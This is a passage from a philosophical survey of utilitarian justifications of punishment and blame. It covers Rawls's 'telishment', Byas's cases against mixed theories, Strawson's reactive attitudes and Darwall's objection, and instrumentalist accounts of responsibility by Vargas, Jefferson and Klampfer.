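All these replies assume that the sheriff may ask what would do the most good. Rawls (1955), in *Two Concepts of Rules*, argues that a utilitarian need not allow him to ask this. He distinguishes justifying a practice from justifying an act that falls under it. Suppose a boy asks his father why J went to jail yesterday. The father answers that J robbed a bank and a court found him guilty. If the boy asks why people put other people in jail at all, the father says it is to keep everyone safe. A judge gives the first kind of answer, about J's past, and a legislator gives the second, about future benefits. Rawls thinks retributivists are right about the judge and utilitarians about the legislator.

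Rawls applies the distinction to an example from E. F. Carritt that predates McCloskey's. In the example, a very cruel crime has become common, and the police can't catch any of the criminals. Carritt says a utilitarian should be willing to hang an innocent man as a warning, if everyone could be made to think him guilty. Rawls asks who would make this decision and by what authority. He thinks we should describe the institution that would permit it and then ask whether that institution would benefit society.

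He calls this imaginary institution "telishment". Senior judges, after consulting the police chief, the justice minister and some legislators, may arrange the trial and conviction of an innocent man whenever they think it best for society, but only during a wave of crimes like the one he is charged with. Rawls sees no good way to check whether these officials are abusing their power, since they work by deceiving everyone. Citizens would know that the institution existed, so when a court convicted someone, they would not know whether to feel sorry for him and would wonder whether they might be next. He concludes that a utilitarian justification of telishment is "most unlikely".

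Rawls compares punishment to a system of prices, which gives people a reason to avoid some actions. Telishment would be like a shop in which prices changed at random and customers learned the price only after agreeing to buy.

This is a strong argument against passing a law that allows telishment. But McCloskey's sheriff wants to break the existing law in secret, and the public can't fear telishment it doesn't know about. Rawls replies that an official who acts within a practice is not free to weigh up each case. In baseball, a batter who asks for a fourth strike because it would be best on the whole has not understood the game. Similarly, a judge who convicts a man he knows to be innocent can't defend this as punishment by citing its good effects.

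The comparison shows that good effects are no defence within the practice. But if an umpire could save ten lives by lying about the count, it would make sense to ask whether he should. The sheriff can also admit that framing a man is not punishment and that his office forbids it, and then ask whether to do it anyway. For a pure act utilitarian, the rules of an office matter only through the effects of keeping or breaking them. Rawls's distinction therefore protects the innocent man only if the sheriff has some further reason to stay within his role. Rule utilitarians face the same problem in the collapse objection.

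Some summaries overstate what Rawls claims for his distinction. He says it makes utilitarianism "much less likely" to justify too much, not that it makes this impossible. McCloskey (1965), in *A non-utilitarian approach to punishment*, argues that rule utilitarianism is no more satisfactory than act utilitarianism here, because it too can require unjust punishments. A society might be so frightened of crime and so trusting of its officials that telishment would do more good than harm. Sprigge agreed with McCloskey on this point and thought it absurd to answer him by switching from act to rule utilitarianism.

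Binder and Smith (2000), in *Framed*, defend utilitarian penology through Bentham. They argue that critics never cite a passage in which the early utilitarians endorse framing anyone, and that Bentham mainly wanted to design a government that would pursue the public good and be seen to do so, which it couldn't do while deceiving its citizens. This is a fair defence of Bentham, who also opposed letting judges hang a man they believed to be a thief without a proper conviction. But their conclusion depends on treating utility as a standard for public deliberation instead of an ethical theory about which acts are right. Someone who accepts the ethical theory still has to say whether the sheriff should frame an innocent person if no one would find out.

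### When the mob threatens the legislature

Many philosophers have adopted what Byas calls two-tiered mixed theories, on which legislators should consider only consequences, while judges and juries should consider only guilt. Hart's mixed theory is the best known. These theories are attractive partly because a judge who follows them will refuse to frame anyone, whatever a mob threatens. Byas argues that the mob can threaten the legislature instead.

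In one of Byas's cases, vigilantes are attacking people for blasphemy, and neither the police nor the army can stop them. If the legislature makes blasphemy a crime, punishable mostly by fines, the violence will end. In another, a party with an excellent penal policy will lose the next election to a much more brutal party unless it introduces some brutal and useless punishments. If legislators should consider only consequences, they should ban blasphemy in the first case and introduce the brutal punishments in the second. Judges would then convict only people who had broken the law.

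Byas thinks these cases are objectionable for the same reasons as the sheriff's. The legislature sacrifices some people for the sake of others, lets an unreasonable mob decide what is right, and uses the criminal law to do the kind of harm it is supposed to prevent. A mixed theorist could reply that giving in would encourage more vigilantes, or that saving people's lives justifies a few fines. But a pure consequentialist can give similar replies about the sheriff. Byas concludes that the objection defeats either both theories or neither.

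The cases differ because a blasphemer who knows the law can avoid the fine by keeping quiet, while the sheriff's victim can do nothing to avoid punishment. Byas replies that the legislature could apply the new law to things people said before it was passed. A mixed theorist who follows Hart could forbid this too, because it gives people no fair opportunity to obey. That would limit the legislature regardless of consequences, but it would not rule out the blasphemy law itself.

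Byas's most realistic example comes from Saul Smilansky, who argued that utilitarians may have to lower the standard of evidence in criminal trials. Suppose that in a country of a million people, a lower standard would convict 40 more defendants a year, of whom 30 are guilty and 10 innocent. If each loses 100 units of well-being in prison, the total loss is 4,000. If imprisoning the guilty prevents 50 assaults that would each have done 100 units of harm, the benefit is 5,000, so a utilitarian legislature should lower the standard. An innocent citizen's annual risk of conviction would rise by 10 in a million, but their risk of assault would fall by about 50 in a million.

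Nagin's review gives some reason to doubt that the real figures are like this, since he found little evidence that making conviction more likely after an arrest deters people. Most of the benefit would have to come from keeping dangerous people locked up. Any court system will also convict some innocent people, so retributivists have to accept some wrongful convictions too. But they can count a wrongful conviction as worse than an assault that does the same harm, while a utilitarian has to count the two equally unless their further effects differ.

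Mixed theorists could require the legislature, too, to punish only people who deserve it, and no more than they deserve. Byas accepts that this might solve the problem, but thinks it would weaken their position. Many mixed theorists doubt that anyone can measure what people deserve before there are laws, which is why they let legislators consider consequences. If it can be measured, they lose one of their reasons for not being retributivists. And if desert limits both the legislature and the courts, the theory is hard to distinguish from the kind of retributivism that already lets consequences influence which deserved punishments are worthwhile.

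### "Did he do it?"

Bennett thinks that utilitarianism makes better sense than its rivals in many areas of morality, but he gives it up on punishment. A utilitarian decides what to do with a defendant by asking which treatment will have the best results. Most of us think it critically important to ask, "Did he do it?" The answer matters to a utilitarian too, but only because the past leaves traces that can affect those results. An innocent prisoner will be bitter because he remembers being somewhere else that night, and evidence of where he was may turn up later.

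Rather than rely on intuitions about sheriffs, Bennett asks us to think of a real case in which we agree that a guilty person should go to prison, and to consider whether the crime itself is directly part of our reason for agreeing. Most people say that it is. He treats excessive punishment as the same problem, since innocence is the point at which the gravity of the offence falls to zero. The utilitarian can object to the effects of punishing the sheriff's prisoner or of jailing the litterer for ten years, but not directly to the gap between the penalty and what the person did.

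Bennett thinks that saying guilty people deserve punishment restates what we wanted to explain. His own explanation begins with our reluctance to hurt one person for the good of many. Suppose that ceremonially hurting a randomly chosen person would reliably make a nasty disease less common. Most of us would hesitate, even if we thought the disease was worse than the hurt. Punishing a criminal also hurts one person for the good of others, but our resentment of what the criminal did to the victim makes us less reluctant. With an innocent person there is nothing to resent, so the reluctance remains. He still allows punishment only when it does some good.

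On this account innocence matters directly, as Bennett wanted. The townspeople's resentment of the framed man doesn't count against him, because it rests on a false belief and the sheriff knows this. But the account depends on our reluctance to use one person for the good of many, which Bennett suspects is largely the result of muddled thinking. He takes this reluctance as given because it seems impossible to change. A determined utilitarian could accept his description of how people feel and still conclude that the sheriff should overcome his reluctance.

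Neither guilt nor innocence matters directly to a pure utilitarian. Ross complains in *The Ethics of Punishment* that utilitarianism justifies punishing the guilty in the same way it would have to justify hurting the innocent, by how much it contributes to the general good. Suppose the sheriff has two prisoners, and the mob will go home if he hangs either of them. Only one of them committed the murder, and he is now too ill to hurt anyone again. He has also convinced himself that he is innocent, so he would be just as bitter about dying as the other man. Nobody else will ever learn which of them did it. If the two men have equally good lives ahead of them, a pure utilitarian has no reason to hang the murderer rather than the innocent man. If the murderer would enjoy the rest of his life slightly more, the sheriff should, on this view, hang the innocent man.

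## Strawson's objection: good effects are the wrong sort of reason for blame

Bennett appeals to our resentment of what criminals did to explain why we are willing to punish them. He took this idea from P. F. Strawson's lecture *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), which tries to reconcile two groups of philosophers who disagree about what would follow if determinism were true. Strawson calls them optimists and pessimists.

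Optimists think we could go on blaming and punishing people even if earlier events determine everything we do, because these practices influence behaviour in useful ways. Smart's treatment of the lazy schoolboy is an example. Optimists grant that blame presupposes freedom, but by freedom they mean only the absence of excuses such as insanity or coercion, which they explain much as Bentham did. Pessimists answer that blame is justified only if the wrongdoer really deserves it, and that nobody could deserve it without a freedom that determinism rules out.

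Strawson agrees with the pessimists that the optimists have left something out. His imaginary pessimist objects that good effects are "not even the right sort of basis" for blame as we understand it. But he thinks pessimists are wrong to fill the gap with libertarian free will, and instead fills it with some familiar facts about how people react to each other.

### Resentment and the objective attitude

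If someone treads on your hand by accident while trying to help you, it may hurt just as much as if he did it out of contempt, but you will resent it far less. Strawson calls resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings "reactive attitudes", because they are reactions to the goodwill, ill will or indifference that people show us. We feel indignation when people show ill will to someone else, and guilt when we have shown it ourselves. He thinks all these attitudes reflect a demand that people show each other a reasonable degree of goodwill.

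Strawson can then explain excuses without asking whether blame would work. Some excuses show that the injury involved no ill will, as when the man who trod on your hand didn't see it, or someone pushed him. You stop resenting the injury but still treat him as an ordinary adult who owes you some consideration. Other excuses are about the person who caused the injury, such as that they are a small child or have severe delusions. These lead us to adopt what Strawson calls the objective attitude and see them as someone to manage, treat, train or perhaps avoid. We can then fear or pity them, but we can't resent them or be grateful to them. We may talk and even negotiate with them, but we can only pretend to quarrel or reason with them.

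We can also take the objective attitude towards ordinary adults, for example to get relief from a difficult relationship or to work out a policy. Strawson thinks nobody can keep this up for long, so he doubts that believing in determinism could ever make us give up the reactive attitudes altogether. He also thinks determinism has no bearing on whether we should give them up. We take the objective attitude towards people with severe delusions because they are incapable of ordinary relationships, and determinism doesn't imply that everyone is incapable of them. He adds that if we could choose whether to keep the reactive attitudes, it would be rational to decide by considering what human life would gain or lose.

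Strawson thinks optimists describe blame and punishment as if we always took the objective attitude towards offenders. He calls this "a one-eyed utilitarianism", because it considers the effects of these practices but overlooks the attitudes they express.

### Misdescription and disrespect

People who cite Strawson against utilitarians often conflate three complaints: that utilitarians misdescribe blame, that they treat people disrespectfully, and that they give the wrong kind of reason for blaming.

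Bennett (2008), in *Accountability (II)*, a revision of a 1980 paper, argues that Moritz Schlick's account of accountability misdescribes blame. Schlick held that people are accountable for their acts if moral pressure, such as threats or disapproval, can influence them. Bennett concedes that this is roughly right about who is accountable. If a brain tumour makes a man violent, he isn't accountable, and threats would probably not have stopped him. But someone who applies moral pressure as a kind of therapy can be cheerful about it, while real blame involves some hostility. Schlick's followers reply that we would be better off without the hostility. Bennett answers that they should then also want us to give up gratitude and admiration and to encourage kindness purely as therapy, which they never recommend.

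Smart escapes part of this complaint, because he admits that ordinary blame involves more than he will defend, and someone who wants to change a practice need not have misdescribed it. That still leaves the question of what he would put in its place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Gary Watson's complaint that if blame were only a judgement, we would be "mainly moral clerks, recording moral faults". Smart might not mind this. A utilitarian can also keep gratitude because it makes people happy and try to drop resentment because it doesn't. Bennett himself thinks this ideal deserves discussion. When people tell him that you can't really love someone you never get angry with, he replies that men have also said you can't really love a woman you never beat.

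Victoria McGeer, in *P. F. Strawson's Consequentialism* (2014), explains why utilitarian blame can seem disrespectful. Optimists agree that we should blame only people who can think and decide for themselves. But if we blame them purely to steer their behaviour, we treat them as objects to condition with rewards and punishments, and so disregard the capacity that made it appropriate to blame them. Strawson also says that only the authorities could act on a proposal to treat everyone this way.

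This complaint is only about how we influence people. McGeer points out that it is fine to argue with people in the hope of changing their minds, but wrong to drug them or hit them on the head for the same purpose. The injured pedestrian can want the driver to be more careful in future and still tell her honestly why he is angry. A utilitarian will usually recommend honesty too, since people hate to find out that someone has been managing them. But if the driver would never discover that his anger was an act, a pure utilitarian can object to the pretence only if it has other bad effects.

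### A bribe to believe

A utilitarian who describes blame accurately and blames people honestly may still be giving the wrong kind of reason for it. Suppose someone offers the pedestrian £1,000 to believe that the driver was drunk. The money gives him a reason to want to believe it, and perhaps to visit a hypnotist, but it isn't evidence that she was drunk. Similarly, if his resentment would make the roads safer, he has a reason to want to resent her, but this doesn't show that she did anything wrong.

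1. To resent someone is partly to see them as having shown ill will or a lack of concern.
2. So a reason of the right kind for resenting them must help to show that they did.
3. The good effects of resenting them do not help to show this.
4. So these effects are not a reason of the right kind for resenting them.

Stephen Darwall developed the objection in *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), which Miller discusses at length in *"Freedom and Resentment" and Consequentialism* (2014). In one of Darwall's examples, someone is standing on your foot. Your pain gives anybody who can relieve it a reason to do so. If you demand that he move, you give him a different reason, which depends on your authority to make the demand. Even if he could reduce the total amount of pain by staying, because this would shock two other people into not hurting anyone, your demand would still be a reason for him to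 move. Darwall thinks we hold people responsible by making demands of this kind, and a reason to want authority over someone isn't a reason to believe we have it.

Darwall applies the objection to rule utilitarians as well, because he accepts Mill's claim that to call an act wrong is to imply that someone ought to be punished for it. If Mill is right, judging an act wrong partly involves judging what we may hold people responsible for. Darwall argues that the benefits of accepting a rule cannot establish what we may hold people responsible for, any more than the benefits of a single reproach can.

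The parallel with the bribe works better for feelings than for acts. A bribe is not evidence that the driver was drunk, but it is an ordinary reason, though a bad one, to *say* that she was. The pedestrian's reproach and the court's fine are also acts, and people normally consider effects when deciding how to act. So the objection is strongest against utilitarians who define culpability by the usefulness of blame or punishment, as Sidgwick did when he proposed a new meaning for "responsible".

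### When blame fits and when it helps

Other utilitarians can accept the whole argument. Suppose someone whispers a funny joke at a funeral. You shouldn't laugh, because laughing would upset the family, but the joke is still funny. A utilitarian can likewise hold that resentment fits the driver because she took too little care, and ask separately whether it would be good for the pedestrian to feel or express it. Jackson's test, based on the expected utility of what she did, is one way for a utilitarian to say when resentment fits. *Once More to the Limits of Evil* credits Strawson with a similar method, in which we discover when people are responsible by studying when resentment fits.

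Strawson called the pessimists' intuition of fittingness "a pitiful intellectualist trinket", but he was attacking philosophers who used this intuition to argue from libertarian freedom to blame. The utilitarian needs only the idea that resentment can be mistaken, for example if someone pushed the man who trod on your hand, and Strawson agrees that it can.

It is harder to say whether the fact that resentment is fitting gives us any reason to feel it. A pure utilitarian has to say that it doesn't. This may seem odd, because evidence is a reason to believe something whether or not the belief is useful. By the same reasoning, the driver's carelessness ought to be a reason to resent her. But the pedestrian can recognise that she was careless without resenting her. He would be ignoring evidence if he denied that she was careless, but it isn't obvious that he ignores anything if he stays calm.

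Bennett reaches a similar conclusion from Strawson's own account. Among the cases where reactive feelings make sense, he sets apart those where the feelings would do so much harm that we should avoid them, such as a psychoanalyst's dealings with a patient. In the remaining cases we may have these feelings, but we never have to. Calling someone blameworthy therefore means only that it would not be wrong to blame them, never that it would be wrong not to. Bennett admits that many people believe in a further fact about what wrongdoers deserve, but he has found no coherent account of it.

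Bennett therefore treats whether to keep reactive feelings as a practical question, and an easy one, because he thinks life without them would be desolate. He accepts that if we keep them we will sometimes do less good than we could, since we can't feel resentment or gratitude in order to achieve something, and we can't constantly check our feelings against their likely effects. We can, however, decide in advance to exclude these feelings from certain parts of life. A utilitarian could agree with most of this. But if the pedestrian could easily get over his resentment and it was doing nobody any good, a utilitarian would tell him to, while Bennett would leave it up to him.

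Bennett also offers an explanation of why both determinism and indeterminism seem to threaten blame. When we think hard about what caused an act, we take the objective attitude and our resentment fades, whether or not we conclude that earlier events determined the act. We then mistake the fading for a discovery that nobody is to blame. He concedes that he can't explain how thinking about causes could remove a feeling without showing it to be inappropriate.

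### Resentment without calculation

Even if good effects justify blame, it doesn't follow that people should think about those effects when they blame each other. Sidgwick had already said that people need not consciously pursue the aim that makes their conduct right. McGeer describes modern theories of this kind, including one that Peter Railton published in 1984. In these theories, an act is right if it does the most good, but people often do better by not trying to work out which act that is.

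She takes an example from Philip Pettit. Someone who calculated the general benefits of friendship before every favour wouldn't be much of a friend, but someone who never stopped to think might do terrible things out of loyalty. Pettit suggests relying on "red lights" in the situation to tell you when to stop and think. A request to help a friend move a body would be a red light, while you would help him move to a new flat without a second thought.

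We can apply this to blame with some invented numbers. Suppose a man has 100 occasions to reproach someone, and each reproach does 5 units of harm. On 80 of these occasions the other person will listen to sincere anger, which prevents 9 units of harm each time. On the other 20, nothing he says will make a difference.

| How he decides | Reproaches that work | Reproaches that do nothing | Net gain |
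|---|---|---|---|
| Says what he feels | 80 | 20 | 80 × 4 − 20 × 5 = 220 |
| Calculates each time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Says what he feels, but notices half the hopeless cases | 80 | 10 | 80 × 4 − 10 × 5 = 270 |

The man who calculates gets such poor results because people can tell he is calculating. If his reproaches prevent only 3 units of harm each, they do more harm than they prevent, and he does best to stay silent. A man who says what he feels, but stops when he sees a warning sign such as the other person already being in tears, gets the best results. On this view, ten of his reproaches are still wrong, but they are blameless wrongdoing in Parfit's sense.

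Miller proposes a two-level theory based on Strawson's two attitudes. Most of the time we deal with people as participants in ordinary relationships, and take the demands we make on each other seriously. Occasionally we take the objective attitude and ask what it would be best for people to resent and feel guilty about. We can't change our feelings at once, but we can work on them. Miller suggests that a contented meat-eater who watched enough animal-rights campaigners' videos might begin to feel guilty about eating steak. On this theory, an act is wrong if someone with the most useful dispositions to feel guilt and blame would tend to feel guilty about doing it and blame others for doing it. This is close to Brandt's view.

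Miller argues that this theory avoids Darwall's objection because when we calculate, we conclude only that we have reason to become people who make certain demands, not that those demands are legitimate. This is true, but the same holds for the pedestrian who visits a hypnotist to earn his £1,000. He may have an excellent reason to acquire the belief even if it is false. If it were most useful to resent clumsy people as much as cruel ones, then on Miller's theory we should do so, even though the clumsy had shown no ill will. A utilitarian who thinks such resentment is mistaken still needs a separate account of when resentment is fitting.

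### McGeer's Strawson

McGeer thinks Strawson was a consequentialist of this indirect kind. Strawson ends his lecture by saying that the optimist's view is "the right one" if we modify it radically, and that we may have good reason to drop or change practices that turn out not to work. Calling utilitarianism one-eyed also suggests that it is incomplete, not that we should give it up. Miller adds that Strawson gives the phrase about the right sort of basis to his imaginary pessimist and may not fully endorse it.

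McGeer reads resentment as forward-looking as well as backward-looking. When the pedestrian openly resents the driver, he lets her know that he thinks her capable of better. She may explain herself or apologise, and he may then forgive her. McGeer thinks the reactive attitudes are justified because exchanges like this develop people's ability to understand and meet moral demands.

Strawson's text supports only part of this reading. Strawson himself says the pessimist is justified in thinking that talk of social utility alone leaves out something vital. He also says that the reactive attitudes as a whole neither need nor allow an outside justification. He compares them to our habit of drawing conclusions from past experience, which we can refine but could not give up. His remark about gains and losses to human life concerns a choice he thinks we will never have. He clearly accepts that effects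 can be a reason to reform particular practices, but it's doubtful that he thought they justified having reactive attitudes at all.

The view that McGeer finds in Strawson is also not pure utilitarianism. The good she has in mind is better behaviour that people bring about by responding to each other as responsible adults. Suppose a harmless drug in the water supply made everyone just as considerate and just as happy without any resentment, apology or forgiveness. McGeer, unlike a pure utilitarian, could say that something valuable had been lost.

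### A society of "bare blame"

Queloz (2020), in *The self-effacing functionality of blame*, agrees with utilitarians that blame is useful but denies that its usefulness justifies it. He thinks the function of blame is to make people more responsive to moral reasons, and argues that it can't do this if people think of it only as a tool. To show why, he imagines a society of "bare blame", in which people think of blame only in that way.

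A bare blamer can't just grunt at a man who tortures kittens, because the man may learn only to torture them when the blamer isn't looking. The blamer has to give him a reason to stop, such as the kittens' pain. The blamer needn't care about the kittens himself, as long as he thinks things go better when other people do. Queloz thinks the difficulty lies with the person who is blamed.

1. Blame doesn't normally make people more responsive to a moral reason unless they think the blame is justified. Otherwise it is just browbeating, and produces fear or resentment.
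2. While they remain indifferent to the reason, they can't see the blame as justified.
3. Once they care about the reason, they see that it justifies the blame, whatever good the blame has done.

So people who blame others always think of blame's usefulness too early or too late. They are sometimes blamed themselves, so blame can work only in a community whose members think that something other than its usefulness justifies it. Queloz calls blame's function "self-effacing" because blame is useful only if people have other reasons for it, and this requirement explains why they have those reasons. He concludes that the benefits of blame explain why we have the practice, while what people did justifies blaming them.

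This is a good argument against blaming people *for the sake of* the benefits, but it is less convincing as an argument that the benefits don't justify blame. The driver may later think that the pedestrian was right to shout at her, because otherwise she would still be reading messages at the wheel. A patient can be glad of a painful operation in the same way. If the driver also thinks that her carelessness justified the shouting, she has two compatible justifications. But the second may not be separate from the first. A utilitarian agrees that she had a moral reason to watch the road, and the driver can accept this without thinking that she deserved to be shouted at.

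Queloz's argument also depends on what blame is for. Blame may deter other drivers even if the driver who is blamed thinks it unfair. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, some philosophers think the function of blame is to protest, and a protest can be worth making even if it changes nobody's mind.

Queloz also argues, against recent instrumentalists such as Manuel Vargas and McGeer, that someone who believes blame is really justified by its effects will come to see the ordinary reasons for it as a useful pretence and lose confidence in them. Following Bernard Williams, Queloz doubts that keeping the two ways of thinking apart would prevent this. If only an elite knows the real justification, society is not open with its members. If one person thinks about effects only in reflective moments, they still have to fit both ways of thinking into a single life. Miller has replied elsewhere that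 our reactive attitudes are too resilient for occasional reflection to damage them. Queloz answers that, if so, reflection can't improve them either. But an attitude might survive brief doubt and still change over years of effort, as with the meat-eater's growing guilt.

Even if believing the instrumental justification does make blame less effective, that is only a drawback of believing it. Treating this drawback as evidence that the justification is false would be like treating a bribe to believe a claim as evidence that the claim is true. Queloz therefore needs another premise. He thinks our everyday reasons for blaming people have authority by default, and that theorists must show why we should trust a theory more. A utilitarian will reply that blame hurts people, so its defenders must justify it too.

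The two sides may be quite close in practice. Suppose the driver is dying, and a reproach from the pedestrian would only distress her and give him no relief. Queloz allows that blame can be fully justified and still not be the best option, so he could advise the pedestrian to say nothing, as a utilitarian would. They would still disagree about whether her carelessness gave him any reason to speak.

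## Keeping responsibility for its effects: instrumentalist theories since Smart

Smart held that people are responsible for what they do if praise and blame can influence them. Several philosophers have tried to repair this theory. They are instrumentalists about responsibility, who justify holding people responsible by its effects on conduct or on moral agency. But they accept that Smart's version makes blame too much like training a dog. It also has odd implications for people like Owen, who was as careless as Ruth but shrugs off criticism.

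### Two changes to Smart's theory

The first change concerns what blame should achieve. Smart wanted the lazy schoolboy to do his homework and did not much care why he did it. Jefferson finds a broader aim in the work of Richard Arneson, Manuel Vargas and Victoria McGeer, who want blame to make people more sensitive to moral reasons and more willing to act on them. Suppose someone reproaches two drivers for reading messages at the wheel. One stops because she realises how easily she could kill someone. The other still does it, but only when nobody can see her. On the newer theories, blame has worked properly only with the first driver.

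This lets instrumentalists explain why dogs aren't proper targets of blame. A dog can learn to stay off the sofa, but we don't expect it to understand why it should. Jefferson therefore thinks that only creatures who can grasp moral reasons are proper targets of blame. A pure utilitarian can accept this restriction as a rule of thumb, but values sensitivity to moral reasons only for its effects. If fear of a fine prevented more injuries than concern for pedestrians did, they would rely on the fine.

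The new aim also lets instrumentalists keep the resentment and guilt that Smart wanted to give up. Smart thought these feelings rest on a belief in libertarian free will. Arneson's answer, as Jefferson reports it, is that they may be worth keeping for their effects even if Smart is right about that. McGeer and Philip Pettit add that we become better at responding to moral reasons partly because we know other people will judge us. For example, someone alone with the office petty cash may imagine having to explain herself to a colleague, and this may remind her why she shouldn't take the money.

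The second change is that Vargas looks for a benefit over time from the whole practice of treating people as responsible, whereas Smart looked for one each time we do so. Vargas can therefore accept that a particular person's indignation may influence nobody and still give it a place, because the practice works better and lasts longer if such indignation is common.

Cabantangan (2024), in *Playing the Game of Praise and Blame*, describes Vargas's justification of blame as having two tiers. Suppose a friend takes money from your wallet. At the first tier, you are justified in blaming her because she took it on purpose, which shows ill will. You needn't ask what blaming her will achieve. If she had mistaken your wallet for hers, blame would be out of place. At the second tier, we ask why we should have rules of blame that depend on what people did and intended. Vargas answers that living by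 these rules makes people more responsive to moral considerations, which he calls building "better beings".

Rawls similarly distinguished a practice from the acts that fall under it, and a pure act utilitarian will again insist on judging each reproach by its own effects.

### Who counts as responsible

Someone who agrees that blame is a useful practice must still decide whom it applies to. Instrumentalists give different answers.

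| Theory | What makes someone responsible | What justifies blame |
|---|---|---|
| Arneson | Praise or blame for the act would change how likely they are to act that way again | Its good effects |
| Vargas | They have certain capacities, which Vargas specifies separately from the effects of blame | Rules about ill will, which Vargas justifies by their long-term effects on moral agency |
| McGeer and Pettit | They can respond to moral reasons, with help from other people's real or imagined reactions | It develops this ability |
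| Jefferson | Being held responsible can develop or maintain their moral agency | The practice's overall effects on moral agency, provided the person blamed is responsible |

Arneson stays closest to Smart. By his definition, which Klampfer quotes, Owen is responsible for running the red light only because a reproach would make him slightly less likely to do it again. If it made no difference, he would not be responsible. Jefferson requires only that Owen can generally learn from being held responsible. Owen may ignore a stranger's reproach because he doesn't respect the stranger. If he would take the same criticism seriously from his sister, he is still a responsible agent, and the failure of the stranger's reproach does not excuse him.

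### The incorrigible, the dead and the very young

A swindler who has no concern for his victims, and cannot acquire any, cannot learn from blame. Some philosophers think psychopaths are like this, though Jefferson notes that the evidence is disputed. She concludes that such a man would not be morally responsible. We could still call him callous, and a court could still threaten him with prison, but it would be pointless to expect him to see that he had done wrong.

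Vargas resists this conclusion, because he does not make responsibility depend on whether blame can influence someone. McGeer objects that under Vargas's rules we should then usually blame psychopaths, although blaming them does nothing to build better beings.

Jefferson's conclusion is easier to accept about someone who never could understand morality than about someone who has stopped responding to criticism. Suppose a company director has cheated his customers for forty years and become so used to criticism that nothing can influence him now. Jefferson thinks such people are very rare, and that when in doubt we should hold people responsible. She could also say that he was responsible while he was hardening himself. But the customers he cheated this year want to blame him for what he did to them, and if he really is beyond influence, Jefferson has to say he is not blameworthy for it.

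Jefferson also considers a very wise person who still occasionally does wrong but can't develop any further. She too would seem to escape blame. Jefferson doubts that such a person could exist, because anyone who commits avoidable wrongs still has something to learn. If such a person fails only when morality demands an extraordinary amount of her, Jefferson thinks she shouldn't be blamed anyway.

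Nobody can influence the dead, so if a careless driver dies in the crash she causes, Jefferson's theory implies that she was blameworthy while she was alive but, strictly speaking, no longer is. This is hard to reconcile with the thought that culpability depends on what the driver knew and could control at the time, since her death changes neither. Vargas can avoid the problem because his rules concern the ill will the driver showed. Jefferson replies that it can still be right to condemn what the driver did, partly because living people care about how others will remember them. Jefferson returns to the question in *Blaming the dead* and argues that blaming the dead can make sense and be justified, though not in every case.

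Small children raise the opposite problem, because they are easier to influence than adults but less responsible. In Jefferson's example, little Jane kicks little Jimmy. Vargas can say that Jane is not yet responsible but that it is useful to treat her as if she were, since this is how she will become responsible. Jefferson cannot say this, because on her account someone is a suitable target of blame if and only if they are responsible.

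Jefferson answers that both come in degrees. An adult tells Jane off, asks how she would feel if someone kicked her, and perhaps takes away her half hour of computer games. This is gentler than how we treat an adult who kicks a child, and it involves more explaining. If a one-year-old hits someone, we just take hold of the hand and say no. Jefferson concludes that we treat Jane as partly responsible because she is partly responsible. How responsible she is depends on how well she can understand moral reasons and act on them, not on how easily we can change her behaviour.

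This is a sensible account of Jane, but it brings Jefferson's view closer to Vargas's. Jane's degree of responsibility now depends on the capacities she already has. Blame's potential to develop those capacities further seems to affect only whether she counts as responsible at all.

Brandenburg, in *Consequentialism and the Responsibility of Children*, criticises theories like Jefferson's, on which we hold children and adults to moral norms for much the same purpose. She thinks a forward-looking theory should distinguish the two. *Navigating Between Punishment, Avoidance, and Instruction*, by White, Schaller and colleagues, gives her some support. In four studies with 2,085 participants, adults were more likely to explain to a child wrongdoer than to an adult one why the action was wrong, and more likely to avoid the adult. If people mostly avoid adults who do wrong, then cultivating moral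 agency is a better description of how we respond to Jane than of how we respond to other adults.

### Blaming one person to improve others

In Smart's example, Tommy is too stupid for threats to affect him, and he hasn't done his homework. If the schoolmaster blames him in front of the class, Tommy will learn nothing, but his lazy classmates may start to work. Jefferson admits that this is a problem for her account. Tommy isn't responsible on her account, but effects on everyone who takes part in the practice of blame, including his classmates, help justify it.

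She considers four responses.

1. Accept that blaming Tommy is justified if others benefit enough.
2. Stop counting the effects of blame on other people.
3. Forbid blaming people who are not responsible, whatever the benefits.
4. Show that blaming such people does not improve anyone else's moral agency.

She rejects the first two and combines the others. Her example for the fourth is severely autistic teenagers who cannot speak and who attack their families when under stress. Their families may have to restrain them, but treating them as fully blameworthy would show a lack of compassion and a misunderstanding of moral agency, so nobody would become a better person by doing it.

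This is convincing about people who know the teenagers well, but less so about Tommy's classmates, who may think he is lazy and may come to see that work matters. So in some cases Jefferson has to rely on the rule against blaming people who are not responsible. She says she can adopt this rule because someone can justify responsibility by its effects without being a consequentialist about everything else, and can accept that people have rights. Hart limits punishment in a similar way.

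A pure utilitarian cannot treat the rule as absolute. If blaming Tommy would benefit the class enough, with no worse effects elsewhere, the schoolmaster should blame him. The utilitarian can at least avoid saying that Tommy *is* responsible. Jefferson notes that Arneson distinguishes whether a boy is responsible from whether a utilitarian like Smart would approve of treating him as if he were.

### Klampfer's replies to the critics

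Klampfer defends a simpler theory than Jefferson's. He defines people as responsible for an act if praising or blaming them for it would do good by improving their own and other people's future conduct. Taken literally, this implies that Tommy is responsible if enough lazy boys hear him being blamed. Arneson avoids this by counting only the effect on the person blamed.

Klampfer answers five common objections, the most general being that his theory doesn't match what people ordinarily mean by responsibility. He replies that the ordinary notion is too confused to be worth matching, citing work by Joshua Knobe and John Doris. People judge differently depending on whether a case is described in abstract or concrete terms, and on whether the wrongdoer is a friend or a stranger. They also give people less credit for good side effects that were foreseen but not intended, but don't reduce the blame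 for bad ones. But Klampfer suggests that a consequentialist could justify such differences between praise and blame, because correcting moral faults is more urgent than encouraging moral excellence. If so, these differences are not good evidence of confusion.

T. M. Scanlon objects that whether blame is useful depends on too many things besides the act. Klampfer accepts that if two people do the same thing for the same reason, we may have to blame one much more because he or she is harder to change. For instance, if only a very harsh reproach would get through to Owen, he should get one, while Ruth gets a mild one. Klampfer points out that we already tolerate large differences between sentences for similar crimes. This is a weak defence, since many people who tolerate those differences think they are unfair.

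Klampfer answers the complaint that some of this blame would be undeserved with his arguments against desert, and adds that desert may matter less than people think. If "she deserves blame" means only that the world is better if she gets it, we can weigh that against the benefits of people behaving well. He admits that this reply is weaker if a claim about desert is directly a claim about what we ought to do.

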